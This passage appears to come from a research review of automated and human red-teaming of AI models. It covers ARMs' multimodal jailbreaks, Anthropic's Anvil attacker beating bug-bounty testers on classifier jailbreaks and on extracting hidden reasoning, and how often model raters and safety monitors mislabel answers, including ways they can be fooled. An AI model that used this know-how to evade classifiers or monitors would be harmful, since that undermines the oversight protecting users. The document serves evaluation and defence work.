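Chen and colleagues guard against this by listing results for 45 categories of risk. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ARMs succeeded on at least 90% of requests in 32 categories and on at least 40% in every category. But 39 of the categories contain only five requests each, so a score above 90% in one of those means five successes out of five, and the lowest score, 40% for system security, means two. Five requests are enough to show that a rule is breakable, but too few to represent all the ways of breaking a rule against, say, market manipulation, or the legitimate questions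 about markets that a model should answer.

The requests in the regulatory sets explicitly violate the rule they belong to, so the results don't cover false positives or edge cases. ARMs' memory is also skewed towards clear violations, because it keeps the most harmful attack in each cell and discards milder ones. This suits an attacker, but a developer who wants examples on both sides of the policy's threshold would have to generate them in some other way.

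Harm categories also leave out whatever their writers overlooked, as ShieldGemma 2's taxonomies do. The team drew 13 categories from the EU AI Act, and ARMs makes no attacks on harms outside that list.

### From attacks to a dataset

The team used ARMs to build ARMs-Bench, a dataset of 30,000 attacks in 51 risk categories. Of these, 27,776 are single-turn and 2,224 are conversations of 4 to 12 turns. The harmful requests and risk definitions came from existing benchmarks and regulations, and ARMs turned them into successful image-text attacks.

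For a standard test, the team chose 1,020 of the attacks, 20 per category, that were harmful, varied and effective on more than one model. Comparing models requires a fixed set because ARMs adapts its attacks to each target. But since these attacks were selected for having succeeded, a model's failure rate on them doesn't estimate how often a typical attack would succeed, let alone how often ordinary users would receive harmful answers.

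The rest of the dataset is for training. The team used other models to replace each harmful answer with a refusal that explains which rule the request breaks. They then fine-tuned InternVL3-38B, an open model that reads images and text, on a mixture of the attacks and ordinary data. The table compares the resulting model with a version trained only on the ordinary data and one trained on JailbreakV, an existing multimodal safety dataset. The last two columns give success rates in per cent for ARMs, X-Teaming and SI-Attack, in that order.

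| Training data | Accuracy on MMMU | StrongReject | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 64.9 | 95.0 / 80.8 / 66.5 | 89.2 / 53.8 / 70.8 |
| With JailbreakV | 60.0 | 98.0 / 86.5 / 20.6 | 87.7 / 56.9 / 16.9 |
| With ARMs-Bench | 64.5 | 69.6 / 17.3 / 0.0 | 29.2 / 3.1 / 0.0 |

Training on ARMs-Bench made the model much more resistant, including to attackers that hadn't produced the training examples. Training on JailbreakV helped only against SI-Attack. The variety of ARMs' attacks is a plausible reason for the difference, although the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the explanations in the refusals.

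ARMs itself still scored 69.6% on StrongReject after the training. An attacker that keeps searching can look for weaknesses the training left, so a developer would presumably need several rounds of attack and training.

The fine-tuned model kept its general abilities fairly well. Its score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, hardly changed, but its accuracy on a harder version fell from 42.9% to 40.5%. Neither test measures whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests. This is an important gap in the comparison, because refusing too much is the easiest way to lower an attack success rate. A model that refused anything suspicious would reduce every attacker's success rate to 0% and might still do well on MMMU, which is unlikely to contain suspicious questions.

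### Anthropic's comparison with people

ARMs was compared only with other automated attackers, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has compared an automated attacker directly with human testers. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty could find together. The bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

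According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October 2026 and announced this on 19 October. Its system attacked the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons, using the same eight questions as the bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic tested three generations of classifier, giving 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other.

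The October announcement doesn't name the system, but it is almost certainly Anvil, an attacker Anthropic described in a technical post published by 13 November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account of that post, gives the same biology results for Anvil as the announcement does for the unnamed system.

Anvil runs many independent copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy talks to the target and adapts its next request to the reply. Researchers can suggest starting strategies. 智东西 reports results in three fields, including cybersecurity and information security. In the cybersecurity tests, the target had to carry out attack tasks in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. In the information-security tests, the attackers tried to extract reasoning that the model is supposed to keep hidden.

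| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 24 question-classifier pairs | Best bounty submission for each pair | More severe in 23, equal in 1 |
| Cybersecurity, 24 task-model pairs | 2 valid successes in 22 pairs tried | 24 successes |
| Requests before the first substantial leak of hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

In one biology bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, with weaker ones for three more. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that yielded significant harmful information. It also did better on average when Anthropic compared equal numbers of requests, so its advantage doesn't come only from sending more of them.

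Anvil also found better universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on many questions after small changes. Anthropic compared the best two from people with three from Anvil, and Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case. Five templates is a very small sample, but universal jailbreaks are especially dangerous because many people can use one that a single person finds.

### How fair the comparison was

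Anthropic set the goal, built both the attacker and the classifiers, and judged the result. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that the company presented no independent validation. Each of Anvil's successes is also a failure of Anthropic's own safeguards, so the result is not entirely favourable to the company. But Anthropic wanted to meet its goal, and its test, whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

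The comparison with human testers depends heavily on how one measures severity. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement who or what rated the jailbreaks, or whether the raters knew which came from people. It has acknowledged elsewhere that the field has no agreed framework for describing jailbreak severity. If a model did the rating, Anvil may have had an advantage from optimizing against similar ratings during its search.

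The 24 biology pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they contain only eight different questions and a method that works on one generation of classifier may well work on the next. The questions concern some of the worst harms, but biological weapons are only a small part of what a safety policy covers.

The budgets are hard to compare because the 430 hours are human work, while the 24 to 48 hours are apparently elapsed time for a system running many copies at once. A developer choosing between the two would want to know what each cost, including computing. When a model is close to release, elapsed time may matter more than cost, and Anvil has a clear advantage there.

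Anvil and the bounty participants may also have had different access to the classifiers. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's earlier automated attacker lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. An attacker who can see scores can tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through, even when the classifier still blocks it. If the bounty participants learned only that a request was blocked, part of Anvil's lead came from better information. The earlier system completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks on a similar budget, and Anvil completed 118, so the tools and freedom that Anthropic gives an attacker matter.

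In the cybersecurity comparison, the human score depends on Anthropic's rule that the protected target must carry out every step itself. The outside experts reported 11 successes, but Anthropic examined their records and rejected nine because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code.

The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker wouldn't follow it and could combine models as the experts did. The nine rejected attacks may therefore be useful evidence about the threat, even if they don't count as failures of the target model.

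The human experts in the information-security test sent about 2.04 million requests, far more than people could have typed, so they must have used scripts or models of their own. Anvil sent about 132,000. The test therefore compared experts using their own tools with a system that directs itself. The ratio of 235 to 1 in the Chinese headline compares just one first discovery on each side, which luck can easily affect. A more reliable result is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. The worst leaks that the two sides found were about equally severe.

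### What people found that Anvil missed

Anthropic also compared the kinds of attack that people and Anvil used in biology. It sampled attempts from both, and Claude described the strategies and sorted them into 54 groups. Both had used 30 of these groups, people alone had used 18, and Anvil alone had used six.

People therefore covered 48 of the 54 groups and Anvil covered 36. Anvil found the more severe jailbreaks but missed more than a third of the approaches people tried. People's wider coverage may be partly due to the number of participants, since many people with different backgrounds are likely to have different ideas. Copies of the same model are less likely to produce different approaches, which resembles mode collapse on a larger scale.

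The strategies that only people used were mostly weaker, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared groups. The strategies Anvil missed may still be worth testing, because a weak strategy may become a strong one after the developer blocks the better ones or somebody improves it. The medians also don't show how strong the best attack in each group was.

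The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many strategy groups neither side found. Anvil used 30 of the 48 groups that human testers used, or 62.5%. If the 36 groups Anvil found were also 62.5% of all possible groups, the total would be about 58, with about four undiscovered. This assumes the two searches were independent, which they probably weren't. Researchers could give Anvil strategies that people already knew, and some approaches are easy for anyone to think of. Both increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The true number of undiscovered groups could be much larger, and more runs of Anvil alone might not reveal it.

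The sorting is also open to doubt. Claude, which powers Anvil, defined the groups, and a human expert might have split or merged them differently. A strategy that appears on only one side may also have been used on the other, in an attempt the sample left out. The numbers are still the best evidence on coverage in this comparison, and they suggest that people had better coverage.

Anthropic and other developers have treated automated and human testing as complementary. Anthropic's undated post *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* describes automation as a possible complement to manual work. Google also uses both for its Gemini models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says testers from the two government institutes "materially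 improved the security of our systems". None of this proves that people find things machines can't, and the government testers may use automation too. Together with the 18 human-only strategies, however, it is a good reason not to drop human testers just because an automated attacker did better on severity.

### Attackers that refuse, and defences that adapt

A model's safeguards can stop it from working as an automated attacker. When Anthropic turned on safeguards for the Claude model that drives Anvil, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of test sessions, most of them at the first request. Anvil's results must therefore come mainly from a model without those safeguards, which Anthropic can use but an outside tester normally can't.

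Skye and Eam (2026) faced a related limit in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They had OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol retrain a variant of Google's Gemma 4 12B that complied with most harmful requests, and measured its progress with questions from public test sets. They removed all biological and medical questions beforehand to avoid triggering safeguards. Testers who depend on commercial models may therefore have the least automated coverage where failures would be most harmful. Human testers can fill this gap, and so can openly available models, although ARMs' weaker results with Qwen3-235B suggest that changing the attacker may make testing less effective.

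Anvil also shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a fixed collection of past attacks. Anthropic used it to improve the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. When the company replayed old attacks, the share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. But Anvil could still get through when it was free to adapt. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak rose about 3.4-fold, from 2,631 to 9,003. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than the replay test alone would suggest.

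Successful extraction in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes in the same period and doesn't credit the whole decline to Anvil. These figures are still valuable because they come from attackers that the developer didn't design.

### The missing comparison on images and audio

Neither study compares human testers with automated attackers on images or audio. The attacks that 智东西 describes for Anvil use text and code. ARMs uses images, but Chen and colleagues compared it only with other automated methods.

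The success rates reported for Appen's red-teamers and for ARMs can't show whether people or machines are better at attacking through pictures, because the two were tested differently. Appen's red-teamers, who used images in half of their prompts, succeeded about 19% of the time on GPT-4o, while ARMs succeeded between 77% and 94% of the time on the same model. But Appen's red-teamers wrote each prompt in advance and had only one try, whereas ARMs could revise its attack for up to 30 turns. Appen also used human raters and counted even mildly harmful answers as successes, while ARMs used a model rater and, for the regulatory sets, counted only the most harmful answers. The requests were different too.

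The result could differ from Anvil's because pictures give an attacker more to vary, which should favour a machine that can make thousands of attempts. But ARMs mostly uses images to disguise a request that is already harmful in words. An attacker would need a different skill to invent cases like the rooftop photograph, and a rater that could recognize when it had succeeded.

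## How often model raters mislabel, and in which direction

A model rater is a language or vision-language model that labels examples in place of a human annotator. Model raters scored ARMs' attacks and labelled the training images for ShieldGemma 2, so the value of both depends on how often the raters were wrong and in which direction. If a rater misses violations, the target model looks safer than it is, and a classifier trained on the labels learns to let violations through. Flagging harmless examples makes the target look less safe than it is and trains the classifier to block too much.

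Researchers usually check a model rater by having people label a sample of the examples it labelled. The agreement they report ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance.

### Answers to image attacks

Three studies of vision-language models give enough detail to count errors in both directions. *Reading Scene States* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to rate 50 answers from InternVL3.5-8B, an open model. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate 375 answers, most of them to prompts from JailbreakV. These two studies used the majority verdict of three annotators on the same answers as the reference. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to rate 100 answers that the research team had labelled by hand.

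| Rater | Answers | Agreement with people | Kappa | Violations missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 92% | 0.78 | 4 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 375 | 92% | 0.82 | 19 of 240 | 12 of 135 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | 80% | 0.59 | 12 of 43 | 8 of 57 |

(The error counts for GPT-4o mini and the kappa for GPT-5.4 mini are calculated from the published figures.)

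Each rater missed more violations than it falsely flagged, so the measured attack success rates were too low. GPT-4o mini's labels gave a rate of 72%, compared with 80% from human labels. The gap was smaller for Claude (62% against 64%) and GPT-5.4 mini (39% against 43%).

Misses and false alarms offset each other in a success rate, so much of the labelling error doesn't show up. GPT-5.4 mini's rate was only four points off, although it mislabelled 20 of the 100 answers. That may be good enough for estimating roughly how often a model fails, but the errors are more of a concern for a developer who trains on the labels, because every wrong label goes into the data.

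GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (90% to 94% of the time). But all four of its errors were violations it missed, and its labels gave a success rate of 72%, below the 76% to 82% from individual annotators. GPT-5.4 mini, a much newer model, did worse. The choice of examples and the scoring rule probably matter at least as much as the rater's general ability. *Seeing Through Conflicts* counted an answer as unsafe only if the rater scored it 5, and a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed violations.

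*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), which extends Röttger and colleagues' *MSTS*, found much weaker agreement. Kappa between its two model raters and human annotators was only 0.20 to 0.30. Giving the raters reference answers for comparison raised kappa to between 0.45 and 0.55, still well below the agreement between the human annotators. The raters' F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.6 to 0.7, which may look more promising than it is, according to the paper.

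*EviSafe* (2026) gave its rater, GPT-5.4, the correct annotation for each scenario. The rater then agreed with people on 92.5% of 200 records about what the tested model had decided (a kappa of 0.89), and on 84.3% about the evidence it had used. But GPT-5.4 only compared answers with the annotation and never saw the image, so the result can't show whether it would have recognized the danger in the picture by itself.

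Reference answers and correct annotations help a rater, but if people produce them, some of the human work moves from judging answers to preparing each test case. In *FORTRESS*, for example, annotators write the questions that the machine grader uses.

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger human check, covering 2,869 answers. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, but the paper still reports "non-trivial judge error" against their settled labels. They found only 45 of the 1,435 answers to ten harmless prompts harmful. A rater that wrongly flagged 5% of the other 1,390 would raise about 70 false alarms.

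These studies all tested raters on a model's written answers, whereas the rater for ShieldGemma 2 had to label the image itself. The closest evidence is from *VLSU*, where models often misjudged image-text pairs whose danger came from the combination. A rater with the same weakness would often label the rooftop photograph and its caption as safe, and a 92% agreement rate on written answers would not measure this kind of error.

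### Clear cases and hidden misses

The best result comes from a text-only study. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two model raters with the majority label of three human annotators on 100 answers. GPT-4 matched the majority on 96 answers (a kappa of 0.92) and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 94 (0.88).

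The annotators almost never disagreed (kappa 0.97), and Lin and colleagues conclude that the cases were well defined. Annotators agreed less in *Reading Scene States* (0.75) and *UnsafeBench* (0.47). A rater that does well on cases where everyone gives the same answer may do much worse on cases that people have to think about. The 96% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can recognize obvious violations and refusals, but not that it can replace annotators across a whole policy.

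High overall agreement can also hide a large share of missed violations. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) compared GPT-4.1 with two annotators on 400 text answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on 92.5% of the answers, missed a violation in 6%, and flagged something harmless in 1.5%.

The six per cent is a share of all the answers, most of which were harmless. In the paper's main results, GPT-4.1 flagged 69 of the two target models' answers to these prompts. If these were the same answers that people checked, people must have found about 87 violations, and GPT-4.1 missed 24 of them, or more than a quarter. It mainly missed subtle violations, such as misinformation or persuasion phrased as a reasonable argument, and was much better at spotting direct harmful instructions.

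Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, missed only six violations on the same sample but wrongly flagged twelve harmless answers. Switching to Qwen from the other rater would therefore have raised the measured success rate by six points.

### Two raters, opposite results

At the low end, *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a rater could be nearly useless on one target model and accurate on another. *MultiBreak* is a text-only benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks. People checked how two raters, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and a small GPT model, labelled answers from five target models. The paper calls the GPT model GPT-4o mini in one place and GPT-4.1 mini in another.

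Song and colleagues give only rates, but these fit a sample of 149 answers per target, from which the underlying counts follow.

| Target | Violations, according to people | Caught by Llama Guard | Caught by GPT rater | Harmless answers flagged (Llama Guard, GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 134 | 109 | 5 | 9 and 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 | 114 | 13 | 5 and 1 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 98 | 28 | 1 and 1 of 41 |
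| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 79 | 93 | 8 and 6 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 138 | 107 | 127 | 0 and 2 of 11 |

The GPT rater flagged about 90% of violations by Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, but fewer than 10% of those by DeepSeek and Qwen3. Its agreement with human raters on DeepSeek's responses was only 13%.

Across all five targets, Llama Guard missed 117 violations and raised 23 false alarms, so on this sample it too made the models look safer than they were. Misses outnumbered false alarms because most of the answers were violations. Song and colleagues describe Llama Guard as over-flagging, and it did flag 60% of DeepSeek's harmless answers and 56% of Qwen3's, but those percentages are based on only 15 and 9 answers.

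The GPT rater's results on DeepSeek and Qwen3 call for some caution. In the main experiment it counted 27% and 48% of attacks on these models as successful, but it flagged only 3% and 9% of the answers in the human check. The sample may have been unusual, or Song and colleagues may have used different GPT models for the experiment and the check. Even so, the difference between target models is too large to ignore.

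Newer raters still disagreed. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from the Qwen family, gave a success rate of 74% against DeepSeek, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gave 44%. Against Qwen3, they gave 75% and 43%. Against Gemini, Qwen3Guard gave the lower figure, 55% to gpt-oss-safeguard's 59%, so a developer couldn't correct for the difference by adding a fixed number of points.

The choice of rater can change whether people or models appear to write the better attacks. Song and colleagues ran two older benchmarks for comparison: MHJ, written by human red-teamers, and CoSafe, generated with a closed model. Llama Guard put the success rate against DeepSeek at 29% for MHJ and 13% for CoSafe, while the GPT rater put it at 5% for MHJ and 24% for CoSafe. Results from only one of these raters would not support a conclusion about whether human red-teamers write better attacks.

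### Agreement by kind of harm

Raters also disagree much more about some subjects than others. In *MultiBreak*, Qwen3Guard agreed with the GPT rater on 91% of answers about financial theft and economic crime, but on only 22% of those about unlicensed legal or governance advice.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in text for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o mini answer 356 queries. Three hundred asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. Six models then rated the answers. The team had no human labels, so it measured consistency instead of accuracy. Cross-consistency is how much different raters agree on the same answer, and self-consistency is how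 reliably one rater repeats its verdict when the answer is translated or paraphrased.

On violence and related subjects, the raters agreed 92% of the time in English about whether an answer was safe, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. On advice and decisions, they agreed 74% of the time, but mainly because most of them called most answers safe. Alpha there was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

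Unlike the other raters, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. This looks more like a different policy than a mistake. A written rule on such advice might have reduced the disagreement, and without one it is impossible to tell which raters mislabelled the answers.

Self-consistency was better but uneven. Claude Haiku gave the same safety label across translations 80% of the time for advice and 94% of the time for violence. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi version of an answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though it also lacked one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that Gemini detected what an answer contained more readily than what it left out. This weakness would show up under any rule that requires a warning or disclaimer.

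On advice, GPT-4o mini gave every answer the same safety label in all six languages, so its labels were perfectly self-consistent but carried no information. A developer who checked only for consistency would have picked it as the best rater.

### Why raters go wrong

A rater may react more to an answer's topic than to its content. A rater that relies on alarming words will flag an answer that discusses explosives without helping anyone make them, and will pass medical misinformation that contains no such words. This would explain both Llama Guard's false alarms on harmless replies to harmful requests and GPT-4.1's misses on subtle persuasion, but neither team tested this directly.

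The form of an answer can also mislead raters. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a random selection of text answers that five raters had unanimously called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal or in a defensive or educational tone, but most of these still supplied what the attacker wanted. One declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognize. A model rater or hurried annotator who judged it by its opening would label it harmless.

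Raters also mistake harmless answers for successful attacks. Franco writes that single raters often do this because the answer starts by agreeing to help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), cited by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, found that apologetic or wordy phrasing also changes raters' verdicts.

Another cause is that raters tend to apply their own default standard of safety. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 raters on text, including general models and specialized safety models. The raters could learn from new information, but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their defaults. One of the main attractions of machine labelling is that a developer can rewrite the policy and run the labelling again, but if the rater mostly ignores the new wording, the new labels will follow the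 old policy. It is an open question whether this also happens with images. The answer matters for ShieldGemma 2, whose labels depend on Gemini following Google's rules instead of its own defaults.

Researchers also worry that a rater will favour models from its own family. Many of Panda and Rai's targets were Qwen models, so they chose GPT-4.1 as the rater over the more accurate Qwen2.5-72B. The risk remained because GPT-4o mini was also a target. GPT-4.1 missed four times as many violations as Qwen2.5-72B, and Panda and Rai hadn't measured the bias they were trying to avoid.

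*MultiBreak* gives no sign of such favouritism. Its GPT rater caught 92% of the violations by GPT-4.1 mini, a higher share than for any other model. Leniency towards its own family should have lowered that share. Qwen3Guard likewise measured a higher attack success rate against Qwen3 than gpt-oss-safeguard did. These comparisons can't rule out a small bias, but differences between targets had a much larger effect.

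The most serious cause of mislabelling is that researchers validate a rater on one kind of answer and then use it on another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a text rater's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If such a rater missed 10% of violations in validation, it could miss 34% in use, and a true attack success rate of 60% would be measured as about 40%, before counting false alarms.

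*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested text raters on attacks and target models other than those researchers had validated them on. It balanced harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack, so that a rater couldn't score well by relying on how often each attack works. The raters performed close to chance. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help, which means the raters' scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones.

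Balancing the sample makes the test harder than ordinary use, where knowing which attack produced an answer may help the rater label it. But a developer wants the rater to judge the answer itself, and to detect when a usually successful attack has failed. The result also explains how a rater can do well in a paper's appendix but fail in its experiments. An attacker that searches for high scores makes the problem worse, because it selects the unusual answers on which the rater may be wrong.

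Panda and Rai's main finding is that rewriting a harmful request in a fearful, curious or compassionate style makes it more likely to succeed. But they checked GPT-4.1's ratings only on answers to the original, plainly worded requests. It missed subtle harm even in those answers, and it may have missed more when the style of the request affected the answer.

People can also manipulate raters deliberately, by shaping a harmful answer so that the rater labels it harmless.

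### What a panel can correct

A common remedy is to let several raters vote. Suppose that three raters each mislabel 10% of examples and that their errors are independent. A majority is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same example, so its error rate is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Real panels should fall in between. Suppose that all three raters misread the same 6% of examples, perhaps because a harmful answer starts with a refusal, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each rater is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on about 6.5% of examples. Adding more raters of the same kind could not bring the majority's error rate below 6%, and the developer would see all the raters agree on those shared mistakes.

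Franco's study ran automated text attacks on three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) and used a panel of raters to check the results. A first rater flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and five others (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) then judged each one again. An attack counted as successful if at least four of the five called the answer harmful.

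The panel rejected many of the apparent successes. It confirmed only 15.5% of them for one type of attack on Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for another type on Fable 5.1, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the attacking model did the first rating in the Fable test. In most of the other tests, the panel confirmed between half and three quarters. If the panel was right, a developer relying on the first rater alone would usually have overstated the number of successes, sometimes several times over.

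An earlier version of the study used three raters, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it rated, so a yes from either of the other two was nearly always enough for a two-out-of-three majority. The new panel is better balanced but still uneven. Four raters each labelled between 58% and 67% of 6,840 apparent successes harmful, while Gemini labelled only 20% harmful. The new rule requires four yes votes out of five, so when Gemini votes no, as it often does, the other four must all vote yes.

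Franco kept every vote, so the results can be recalculated under other voting rules. The table shows the percentage of attacks counted as successful for the two attack types used on all three models.

| Votes required (out of five) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.45 | 10.39 | 9.91 |
| Two | 4.13 | 9.91 | 9.75 |
| Three | 3.53 | 8.68 | 9.35 |
| Four | 2.72 | 5.76 | 8.19 |
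| Five | 0.82 | 1.37 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 ranks as the safest model under every rule, so that finding is fairly solid. The order of the other two depends on the rule, since Opus 4.8 looks weakest if one or two votes are enough and Fable 5.1 looks weakest otherwise. The absolute figures are even less reliable, because the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 is more than six times as high under a simple majority as under a unanimous vote.

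The votes alone can't show which rule is right. The four raters more willing to flag answers agreed with each other on 81% to 89% of answers and with Gemini on 53% to 59%. They may be correct and Gemini too lenient, or they may share a tendency to over-flag that Gemini lacks. Franco's small manual samples favoured the panel's positive verdicts, but he notes that nobody has checked the results against human labels at scale. Choosing raters from five companies should reduce shared errors but can't remove them, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and may have similar ideas about what a refusal looks like.

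The panel also can't correct the first rater's false negatives, because it never receives those answers. It can only reduce false positives. This is a serious limit, since most of the human checks above found more false negatives than false positives. A developer could at least estimate how many violations the first rater misses by sending the panel a random sample of the answers that rater passed.

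Vishnubhotla and colleagues also doubt that a jury of models is reliable when its members don't share a definition of safety. On regulated advice, where their six raters agreed no better than chance, a majority vote would mostly reflect which models were on the jury. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used six text raters for a narrower purpose, to check whether their defence still beat its rivals when the rater changed, and it did. Such a check can support a comparison between models even if none of the raters gives a trustworthy absolute rate.

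### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic uses a model rater on real traffic as well as in tests. Business Today reports that since June 2026 Claude has assessed many of its own conversations after replying. It records whether the conversation looks harmful, the kind of harm and whether Claude refused. The assessment flags conversations for later investigation, but it doesn't block anything and users don't see it.

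On Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that another classifier, which uses more computing power, flagged as potentially harmful. It caught 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. All three figures measure agreement with that classifier, not with human labels.

The difference could be large. If 1,000 conversations are harmful and the classifier finds 800 of them, Claude would catch 624 of those 800. Its true recall would be 82% if it also caught all 200 that the classifier missed, and 62% if it caught none of them. The lower figure is more likely if the two systems miss the same kinds of conversation, and the published comparison can't show whether they do.

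If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the 1% false positive rate applied to all harmless ones, Claude would wrongly flag about 13 harmless conversations for every harmful one it caught. That may be acceptable if the flags are only used to choose which conversations to investigate, but they would be poor training labels unless someone checked them.

Claude could also miss harmful requests when it rates its own conversations, because an attacker who convinced it that a request was legitimate may have influenced its rating too. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards, and these are the conversations that red-teaming is meant to find.

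## What happens to a model trained on synthetic data and machine labels

A model trained on wrong labels can learn the errors, whereas wrong labels in a test set distort a measurement. The harm to the model depends largely on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Random labelling errors can fall on any example, while systematic errors recur whenever an example has a certain feature. For example, a policy might forbid sexual nudity but exempt medical images, and 2% of the images in the training set might show medical nudity. A careless rater mislabels 10% of all images at random, while a biased rater flags every image of medical nudity but labels everything else correctly.

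| Medical images in the training set | Flagged by the careless rater | Flagged by the biased rater |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1,000 | 10,000 |

A classifier trained on the careless rater's labels sees medical nudity labelled harmless nine times out of ten. If it learns that proportion, it gives such images a violation score of about 0.10, far below a blocking threshold of 0.5. With n medical images, the standard error of the proportion is

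√(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

which is 3 percentage points for 100 images and 0.3 for 10,000. More data therefore averages the errors out. The biased rater's labels teach the classifier a score near 1, and adding images only makes it more certain.

The biased rater is right about 98% of the images, while the careless one is right about only 90%. A developer who chose between them on overall accuracy would pick the biased rater, whose labels teach the classifier to block every medical image. If the same rater also labelled the test set, the classifier would get an excellent score despite this error.

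Training can strengthen a rater's bias. If a rater flags 60% of medical images and the classifier can't predict which ones, the classifier may score them all at about 0.6 and block every one. A rater that catches only 40% of some subtle kind of violation could likewise produce a classifier that misses all of it.

A developer who uses one model to label a whole dataset applies that model's blind spots throughout. Many of the rater errors in the previous section look systematic, such as missing persuasive misinformation or harmful content that follows an apparent refusal. People make systematic errors too, for example when a whole team misreads a guideline.

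### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested classifiers trained largely on synthetic data against thousands of hours of human attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes text classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier screens the user's prompt, and another screens the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

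The team first writes a constitution, a list of plain-language rules that define harmful and harmless categories. The chemical-weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse generates queries across these categories, then generates both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The team creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

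ShieldGemma 2's pipeline made or collected images first and labelled them afterwards. In Anthropic's pipeline, the label seems to come from the instruction given to the generator, so it is wrong whenever the generator fails to follow that instruction. Anthropic also added harmless queries from outside contractors to the synthetic training data to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

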